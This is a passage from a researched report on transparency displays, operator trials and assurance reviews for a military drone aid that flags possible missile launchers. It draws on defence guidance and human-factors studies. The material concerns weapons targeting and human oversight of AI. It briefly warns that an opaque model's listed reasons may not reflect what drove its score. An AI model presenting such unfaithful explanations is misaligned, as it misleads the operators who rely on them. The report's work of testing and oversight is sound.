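- **Level 3:** what it expects to happen, how likely success is and how uncertain the forecast is.

For the launcher aid, level 1 is the box and the label "launcher". Level 2 might be the tube and axles that led to the label. Level 3 might be the chance that the label is right.

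The levels of the agent transparency model follow Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands them and then predicts what comes next. Each level in Endsley's theory builds on the one before, but an operator using the transparency model can skip a level. Someone short of time may need only the proposed action and its expected outcome, Chen and colleagues suggest. Chen and colleagues do not aim to increase trust, since an operator who understands an unreliable agent should trust it less.

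The model covers what the agent is thinking and leaves out independent evidence about the target. A designer therefore has a wider choice than the three levels:

| Information | Example for the launcher aid | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Source evidence | The photograph and a radar detection at the same place | It takes time to examine, and the selection may leave out contrary evidence |
| Confidence | "About 4 in 5 flags like this are right" | Users may reject more correct advice as well as more wrong advice |
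| Reasons | "Tube, four axles" | They can make a wrong flag more convincing |
| Known limits | "Low sun: more false alarms" | Users stop noticing a warning that appears too often |
| Alternatives | "Could be a fuel tanker" | The right answer may be missing from the list |
| Predicted outcomes | "A second look will take 90 seconds" | Users may have no way to check the forecast |

*AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations*, a case study produced with the British defence laboratory Dstl, recommends several of these together. In its worst-case scenario, a commander orders a strike on the advice of a system that used flawed data about civilian movements. The proposed remedies include showing the limits of those data, the reasons for the recommendation and other courses of action. These suggestions are sensible, but the case study does not test whether a commander could absorb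 all this information in time.

### How much information is too much

Chen and colleagues expected workload to rise as displays showed more information, although software could offset some of this by doing calculations for the operator. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) found that workload could fall. In this experiment, 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds per choice. Software recommended one vehicle and was right 75 per cent of the time.

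A basic display showed how much weight the software gave to travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery. A fuller display also showed which vehicle the software rated better on each measure and how it calculated the ratings. With the fuller display, participants accepted more correct recommendations, made correct decisions faster and reported less workload, perhaps because the display did some of the arithmetic for them. But they were also more inclined to agree with the software, and were no better at rejecting wrong recommendations, even though its mistakes were visible as missing symbols or wrong numbers.

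In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds for the same kind of task. Participants made worse decisions with the shorter deadline. More information improved their use of the advice but did not protect them from the effects of having less time. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023) found that people with more information checked the advice less and decided faster, but were no more accurate. Checking less saves time if the advice is nearly always right, but it would be a serious drawback for the launcher aid.

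The benefit also varies between people. In *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025), more information led to more accurate use of the advice only among participants with better attention control. Rajabiyazdi's meta-analysis of ten studies did not establish that showing more information improves performance on average. The launcher team should therefore look at each analyst's results as well as the group's.

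Confidence labels are easy to display, but they brought no overall benefit in the 2024 experiment. Some participants also saw whether the software was "highly" confident, meaning 90 per cent, or "somewhat" confident, meaning 60 per cent. When it was less confident, they rejected more wrong advice but also more correct advice. An earlier study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft, in which low-confidence advice was right only 25 per cent of the time, had better results.

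The difference makes sense. Someone who rejected all the advice that was correct 60 per cent of the time would be right in only 40 cases out of 100, compared with 60 if they accepted it all. Rejecting all the advice that was correct 25 per cent of the time would make them right in 75. A "somewhat confident" label is therefore useful mainly as a prompt to check the advice, provided the operator has the time and evidence to do so.

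### Before or after the operator's own judgement

Operators who give their own answer before seeing the advice cannot simply copy it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises research in which this and similar measures reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. It also cites a study of 373 people assessing the risk of psychiatric patients becoming violent, in which three such measures failed.

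People pay little attention to advice that confirms what they already think. Participants in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) spent much less time on the AI's suggestion and explanation when it matched their first choice. If an analyst and the AI both mistake a tanker for a launcher, the analyst will probably only glance at the explanation that might expose the error.

Answering before seeing the AI's advice also takes time. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), participants under time pressure were significantly faster when they saw the advice from the start. People may also resist the extra step. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), which concerns medical emergencies, notes that users considered systems of this kind less useful than others.

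Designers can also show information without any recommendation. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* describes earlier research in which people thought more deeply about explanations when they were shown alone. But in the vehicle experiments reported in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found that extra information improved decisions only when a recommendation came with it. The launcher aid could not completely hide its recommendation, because the analyst knows that an image appears on the screen only if the aid has flagged it.

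### On request or by default

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people use detailed information better when they ask for it. Across two experiments, 161 students could choose a more detailed display for each mission. They chose it 41 per cent of the time, and 33 of them never did. Having the choice did not make their use of the automated advice more accurate.

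Participants asked for more detail when a mission looked difficult, but not when the stakes were higher. In the first experiment, they asked for it in 40 per cent of high-risk missions and 37 per cent of low-risk ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The only penalty for a mistake was a smaller bonus, so soldiers might behave differently. Still, if a tanker looks exactly like a launcher, identifying it will not seem difficult, and the analyst may never ask for the detail that would reveal the mistake. The screen should show a warning about such confusions by default and leave background material for the analyst to request.

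### A screen for ten minutes

Suppose the drone is on a slow search that produces few flags, and the analyst has ten minutes to check each one. The analyst first sees the photographs without the box or score, and records a judgement. The rest then appears:

| Element | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| Full-size photographs from every pass | They are the best evidence about the vehicle, and the analyst can study them before the aid's details influence the decision |
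| A choice of "launcher", "something else" or "unsure" | The analyst commits to a view, and the record later shows whether the aid changed it |
| The likeliest alternative, with reference pictures of both vehicles from the same angle | The analyst can compare specific features, even when the aid and the analyst agree |
| Reasons as named parts, such as "tube" and "four axles", outlined on the photograph | The analyst can check each part and notice if the "tube" is a boom |
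| Recent record: "40 of 52 flags on similar missions were launchers" | A score of 0.91 is easy to misread as a 91 per cent chance, and the true chance depends on how common launchers are |
| A warning if the light, height or terrain is outside the tested range | The record above does not apply in those conditions |
| Other reports about the vehicle, with their times and sources | They help the analyst verify the target; a label shows which ones the aid did not use |
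| Nearby protected sites and the time of the next possible pass | The analyst can see the possible consequences and the option of waiting |
| A heatmap, on request | It may help an analyst who suspects a shortcut, but most will learn little from it |

The named parts belong on the screen only if the aid uses a concept model. If it uses an opaque network, the list could look plausible but name parts that did not drive the score, which would be worse than showing no list.

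The analyst must record a second judgement before forwarding the sighting. The system saves both judgements and everything on the screen. If analysts almost never change their first judgement, either they are usually right the first time or they are ignoring the second half of the screen. The team can find out which by including some flags whose correct answers it already knows.

### A screen for ten seconds

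Now suppose a drone operator has ten seconds to decide whether to turn back for another photograph before the vehicle is out of range. This screen needs far less:

| Element | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| A large close-up of the vehicle | The operator can judge a picture faster than a description |
| "Launcher? Could be fuel tanker." | It gives the proposal and the confusion to look for |
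| "Second look: 90 seconds. Fuel sufficient." | The operator needs to know what turning back will cost |
| "Outside tested conditions", only when true | It is a strong reason to take another look |
| Two buttons, "Look again" and "Fly on" | The operator has only one decision to make |

This design uses mostly levels 1 and 3, as Chen and colleagues suggest for urgent decisions. At four words a second, the text of about 18 words would take four or five seconds to read, leaving about half of the ten seconds for the picture. A 40-word explanation would take all ten. Format also affects speed. In *Less or More* (2025), a study of AI recommendations on very small devices, all explanations slowed people down, but structured ones caused only about 40 to 60 per cent as much delay as unstructured ones.

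The screen omits the score, the heatmap and the reasons because the operator has no time to check them. The operator also doesn't have to enter a judgement before seeing the advice. The system saves the omitted information for the analyst and any later investigation. If the operator does nothing, the drone flies on and the flag goes into the analyst's ordinary queue.

Ten seconds is acceptable here because a wrong choice means losing 90 seconds or missing a photograph. The same screen would be unsuitable for approving an attack. If a unit gives someone ten seconds for that decision, a better explanation will not give them time to verify the target.

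### When to use training, slower procedures or a simpler system

Training is the better remedy when a system keeps making the same recognisable mistakes. Analysts can practise on hundreds of the aid's past flags, including the tankers and cranes it got wrong, and learn to spot such mistakes without reading anything extra during a mission. They need new practice whenever the model changes, even if the system also provides explanations. Mohan (2022) points out in *Managing Expectations*, a brief for the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, that users need training to understand the explanations too.

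A slower procedure is better when the evidence is good but one person may misread it. Suppose the team keeps the original threshold, and a second analyst independently checks every sighting that the first one confirms. Each confirms 95 per cent of true alerts and 10 per cent of false ones. Per 1,000 images, the targeting staff would receive:

launchers: 19 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 17.1

other vehicles: 19.6 × 0.10 × 0.10 ≈ 0.2

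The staff would learn of about 86 per cent of launchers, and about 1 sighting in 88 would be wrong. This meets both of their limits, whereas a single analyst could not meet both at either threshold. Each 15-minute batch would take about 30 minutes of work, so two analysts would have no time to spare and the unit would probably need three.

The calculation assumes that the two analysts make unrelated mistakes. If the second analyst accepted half of the wrong sightings that the first had confirmed, about 1 in 18 confirmed sightings would be wrong, just over the limit of 1 in 20. To keep the judgements separate, the second analyst should not see the first one's answer.

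A simpler system is the best choice when operators have neither the time to check an explanation nor a colleague to check their decision. A rule list may find fewer launchers than a neural network, but a crew can learn its rules before the mission and know which vehicles it will misidentify. If no simple model performs well enough, the unit can use the aid only to choose where the drone looks next and leave identifying targets to people with more time.

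## Judging whether a design is ready for testing

Once the team has settled on a model, a threshold and a screen, reviewers have to decide whether the candidate system should go to formal testing. Formal tests take up aircraft, ranges and analysts' time. They also use photographs that the developers have never seen, which lose much of their value once the developers learn the results. Reviewers therefore ask whether the evidence so far makes success likely, and whether the planned tests could reveal a failure. They do not have to decide at this stage whether the launcher aid is ready for a mission.

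### Who reviews the design, and what stops it

Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, propose a process for American projects. Developers first write down what they intend to prove, what evidence would prove it and who will decide whether to accept that evidence. They then assess the system, fix the problems they find and assess it again until those people accept the evidence. The framework is a proposal by specialists inside and outside the Pentagon, not official policy, and it leaves each project to set the roles and pass marks.

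For the launcher aid, a sensible panel would include the test lead, a working analyst, specialists in human factors and security, a legal adviser and an officer from the targeting staff. The chair should not report to the project manager. It helps if the panel meets together, because separate reviewers can each approve a system that is unsafe as a whole. In Kapusta and colleagues' example, security testers look for familiar software weaknesses and a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts, but neither group notices that a doctored image could make the robot move dangerously.

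The panel should agree on what would stop the project before it sees any results. For the aid, these conditions might be:

- it fails the limit on false alarms or on missed launchers
- the screen shows an explanation that failed the faithfulness test
- a high-ranking risk has no owner
- the testers cannot get the model, the data or the logs they need
- the planned tests leave out a condition in which the unit intends to fly

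The panel can also narrow the intended use. If the aid fails only when the sun is low, it could go forward for use in the middle of the day. A senior officer may have the authority to overrule a decision to stop, but should have to give the reason in a signed statement.

All of this depends on someone identifying the project as AI. Porter and colleagues report that the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center once asked acquisition programmes whether they involved AI and got no positive replies, although by its own count several hundred did.

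### The evidence file

The panel works from a single file:

| Item | What the launcher team files | A question for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use and limits | Open desert, by day, from 200 to 600 metres, with an analyst checking every flag | Does the software switch off the flags outside these limits? |
| Data records | The source, date, place and labelling method for each set of photographs | Does any scene appear in both the training and test sets? |
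| Undesirable outputs | A pass mark, a control and an owner for each | What is the control for launchers that the aid misses? |
| Fault-search results | The road shortcut, the repair and the repeated edits | Why does the repaired aid still flag 7 of 100 tankers on roads? |
| Explanation checks | Results from covering the highlighted areas and from scrambling the model | Did testers cover the areas in a different way from the developers? |
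| Operator trials | Right and wrong flags accepted, with and without explanations | Were the participants ordinary analysts working at mission speed? |
| Open risks | Each unresolved risk, with a name and a date | Does the owner have the money and authority to act? |

The Department of Defense distinguishes between verifying and validating data. Verification means checking that the data are correct, sufficient and free from tampering, while validation means checking that they suit the mission. A set of desert photographs with perfect labels would pass verification but fail validation if the unit planned to fly over a port. The data card should therefore record why the photographs were collected and every later change to them, including the addition of any synthetic images.

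The Department of Defense's manual on operational testing distinguishes four sets of data. Developers train the model on the first and adjust its settings with the second. They share the third with the testers, so that both measure the model in the same way. The fourth is an independent set that the department withholds from the developers. It shares no examples with the other sets, includes unfamiliar conditions, and may include faulty inputs. At the end of design, reviewers should confirm that this set exists and that no developer has seen it. The manual does not cover generative AI or reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), so a team building a language-model assistant has to find its own rules.

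### One branch of an assurance case

A file can be complete without showing that the system is acceptable. An assurance case is a structured argument that connects a claim to the evidence for it. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), from a project to build a digital copy of UK airspace, describes the usual parts: a top-level claim, a strategy that divides it into narrower claims, and evidence and a justification for each narrower claim.

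The argument is the easiest part to neglect. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, describe it as the explanation of why evidence from test conditions supports a claim about the system in the field. A team that has claims and test results without this explanation may appear to have assurance, but it hasn't shown that the results support the claims.

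One branch for the launcher aid might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | At most 1 in 20 sightings sent to the targeting staff is something other than a launcher |
| Scope | This model version and threshold, within the intended use, with 20 launchers per 1,000 images |
| Argument | A wrong sighting takes two errors: the aid flags another vehicle, and the analyst confirms it |
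| Evidence on false alarms | The aid flagged 8 of 3,000 images without a launcher, so the rate is probably below 0.5 per cent |
| Evidence on detection | The aid missed 6 of 120 launchers, so it probably detects more than 90 per cent |
| Evidence on analysts | They confirmed 20 of 200 false alerts and 95 per cent of true ones |
| Owner | The test lead |

Taking the pessimistic end of the first two results, 1,000 images would produce:

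launchers forwarded: 20 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 17.1

other vehicles forwarded: 980 × 0.005 × 0.10 ≈ 0.5

About 1 sighting in 36 would be wrong, well within the limit. The analysts' true rate of confirming false alerts could plausibly be 14 per cent instead of 10, but even then only about 1 sighting in 26 would be wrong.

A reviewer should now look for weak points in the argument. The first is how common launchers are. If fewer than about 11 images in 1,000 show one, the design no longer meets the limit at the same error rates. The second is the mix of other vehicles. Suppose the drone searches a supply route where 100 of the 1,000 images show tankers on a road, and the aid flags 7 of them, as it did with the edited photographs. The analyst would see about 11 false alerts and forward one, so 1 sighting in 16 would be wrong. The case should list both conditions as reasons to suspend the claim.

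The evidence on analysts may also be weaker than it looks. If five analysts judged the same 40 false alerts, the 200 decisions concern only 40 vehicles. The alerts also need to be mistakes the aid really made. If the team created easy ones by drawing boxes around random trucks, the 10 per cent would be too optimistic, because the vehicles the aid misidentifies are probably the ones people misidentify too. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns against pooling evidence without considering such shared causes of failure.

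The neighbouring branch, on missed launchers, has almost no margin. The targeting staff want to hear of 85 per cent of launchers. If the aid detects 90 per cent and analysts confirm 95 per cent of the true alerts, the staff will hear of 85.5 per cent. If analysts confirmed only 94 per cent, the result would fall below 85. I would not stop the project for this, because 90 per cent is the pessimistic figure and the aid found 95 per cent in the test, but I would list it as an open risk.

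The argument is much harder to make for software agents. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found eight assumptions behind them, including that a system's behaviour is repeatable and that its connections to other software are fixed. Agents weaken all eight assumptions. An agent may choose its own sources, call on other agents added after the tests, and store memories that change its later behaviour. Richard and colleagues think narrower claims are still possible where the methods are mature. A team probably cannot show that an agent "recommends sound targets", but it may be able to show that separate software blocks the agent from sending any message to a weapon.

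### What the guidebook and the test-strategy template ask for

The February 2025 guidebook on developmental testing is written for government test teams, but much of its advice depends on work that designers do first. The Department of Defense wants an assurance package showing that three things happen dependably: the model does its job, it avoids undesirable behaviour, and the people who work with it use it correctly. A team with excellent accuracy figures but no operator trial has only part of this evidence.

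Designers should provide model and data cards, separate results for average and for worst-case performance, and the means to record what the system does. The programme manager keeps a table, the Integrated Decision Support Key, that matches each upcoming decision to the test data it requires. For the aid, one row might match "start flight tests" to the false-alarm results. If a cell in that row were empty, the panel would know early that the evidence will not arrive in time.

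The CDAO (2024) published four frameworks as a template for a test strategy, covering the model, its integration with other equipment, its use by people, and its performance in realistic missions. According to the guidebook's summary, testers should finish testing the AI component on its own before anyone integrates it. Projects should submit their division of tasks between person and machine as part of the assurance case. Testers should use representative users to judge the quality of training, not engineers, contractors or "golden" crews.

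Under the template, testers should state which definition of explainable AI they adopted and measure how explanations affect users' decisions and the mission. The CDAO acknowledges that no ready-made measure exists, so testers have to design their own trial.

Neither document sets pass marks, and nor do the self-assessment questions in CDAO's *Testing and Evaluation*. One question is whether the team has chosen metrics relevant to the task, but a project could answer yes to every question without recording a number. The CDAO called its frameworks a first step towards more detailed guidance, and they work best as a list of topics for the file to cover.

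### Data rights and built-in recording

The panel can examine only what the contract gives it access to. Porter and colleagues recommend that the government obtain rights to a system's decision software, its learning process and the data it generates. They report that proprietary restrictions had already turned several otherwise transparent systems into black boxes for testers.

The Department of Defense warns that standard contract wording on "data" may not cover training data, and that the wording on "software" may not cover the trained model. A buyer could therefore own the launcher aid's program code but have no right to inspect the training photographs or the model's parameters. The contract should name the training data and the trained model, along with test histories, logs and the right of government testers to run their own trials.

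How a contractor is paid can also affect a design. In one of the department's examples, a contractor is rewarded for a chemical-agent detector that rarely misses an attack. The contractor then penalises misses so heavily in training that the detector may raise too many false alarms to be usable. A bonus for finding launchers would give the aid's developers the same incentive unless the contract also limited false alarms.

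Porter and colleagues also recommend a built-in infrastructure for recording data (BIRD). The system records its own behaviour and sends the records through a secure pipeline for storage and sharing. Testers can then learn from exercises and real missions as well as from formal tests.

The launcher aid's record should include the images the aid did not flag as well as those the analyst saw, because the unflagged images contain the launchers it missed. A two-hour session produces 8,000 images. At 5 megabytes each, they would take up 40 gigabytes, which a ground station can easily store. On a small drone, or for video, the team might have to keep only a random sample. Developers often remove diagnostic equipment before fielding to save weight and power, so the design has to reserve room for it from the start.

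### What the lawyers need

A legal reviewer needs the file in a form that supports a judgement about particular circumstances. As Boothby explained, the review covers only the intended circumstances of use, so a vague description of the use makes the whole review vague. The designers should supply:

- the exact use, including who acts on the output and how quickly
- error rates for each condition and type of object, with the number of separate scenes behind each rate
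- the conditions that nobody tested
- what the analyst can see, check and stop
- the changes that would make these answers out of date

The types of object matter because overall accuracy can hide the errors that concern a lawyer most. Suppose two versions of the aid each wrongly flag 8 of 3,000 images without a launcher, but one version's errors are all military cranes and the other's are all ambulances. An engineer's summary would look the same for both, but the second version endangers vehicles that the law specially protects.

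Under the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, autonomous weapons go through senior review before formal development begins and again before fielding. The first review covers the scope for human judgement and whether the weapon will complete an engagement within the time the commander intended, or else end it or seek new orders. The design must also account for the risk to anyone and anything that is not a target, and the test plans must be realistic enough given the possible consequences. These requirements are partly engineering questions, and a lawyer who first sees the design at the second review can do little to change how it meets them.

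### What to review again after a change

A retrained model needs a new review of the evidence, even if the photographs stay the same, because training is partly random and two runs can produce different models. Kapusta and colleagues call for reassessment after major changes, after signs of unexpected risk, and at regular intervals even if nothing seems to have changed.

Repeating the entire review every time would be wasteful. The team can decide beforehand what each change requires:

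| Change to the launcher aid | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retraining on new photographs | Data checks, error rates, earlier fault searches and explanation checks; operator trials if the kinds of error change |
| A new threshold | Error rates, workload and the assurance case |
| A new screen or explanation | Operator trials, and faithfulness checks for a new explanation |
| A new camera | Data validation, error rates and fault searches |
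| A new region or season | Everything, including the legal review |
| A connection to a weapon | Everything, with a new decision on which rules apply |

The legal adviser should see a summary of every retraining, and reopen the review if the aid makes new kinds of error or performs worse on protected objects. Automated tests can do much of the remaining checking.

Evidence can go out of date even when the software doesn't change, for example when the enemy repaints its launchers or an agent accumulates memories. Richard and colleagues propose setting conditions under which evidence expires and making someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty. The aid's false-alarm result might expire after six months, or sooner if analysts dismiss more than half of its flags in a week. Someone then has to renew the evidence or withdraw the claim it supports.

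### Signs of a paper exercise

The quickest check is to pick one undesirable output and follow it through the file. If the entry for tankers reads "the team will minimise false alarms", there is no threshold, so the aid cannot fail the test. If the entry for explanations contains only a few heatmaps, nobody has tested whether they reflect how the model works. A file with no failed tests is also suspicious, since a serious search for faults in a learned model nearly always finds some.

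It is harder to spot when existing paperwork has simply been relabelled as evidence of responsible AI. DEVCOM Armaments Center's *Application of Traditional Materiel Release Process to DoD Ethical Principles of AI* (2023) describes how a US Army board certifies that equipment is safe, suitable and supportable before units receive it. The presentation argues that this process already provides an assurance case for the Pentagon's five ethical principles. Reusing good evidence saves work, and the centre also plans new measures of data quality. But the presentation treats bias partly as a reliability problem that ordinary reliability reports would reveal. A launcher aid tested only in the desert could get an excellent reliability report despite being strongly biased. For traceability, the presentation relies on staff skills, training and an assessment of how people use the system, but includes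 no test of whether the system's explanations are faithful.

Reviewers may also depend on the project for their pay, promotion or next contract. The Department of Defense expects the data scientists who prepare the data to be heavily involved in checking it, and sometimes to be solely responsible for the checks. These scientists know the data best and should take part, but someone else should repeat a sample of their checks. For the aid, an outside analyst could relabel 200 photographs in a day or two without seeing the original labels. It is also worth asking whether the panel has ever stopped a project.

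Secrecy makes all of this harder for outsiders to check. *Through a Glass, Darkly* distinguishes internal transparency, which lets a military's own users understand a system, from external transparency towards other governments and the public. Armed forces are much more willing to offer internal transparency. Their caution about external transparency is partly justified, since the details can help an enemy. But secrecy also protects weak projects from embarrassment, and outsiders cannot tell which purpose it serves.

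Auditors or scientists with security clearance can still scrutinize the file if they report to someone outside the project. GAO's survey of ten projects is one example, though GAO asked about requirements and oversight and did not test the systems. A ministry could also publish its review procedure, the kinds of test it requires and the number of projects it has stopped. States have sometimes disclosed approximate numbers of nuclear warheads to build confidence, so sensitivity alone does not rule out all disclosure.
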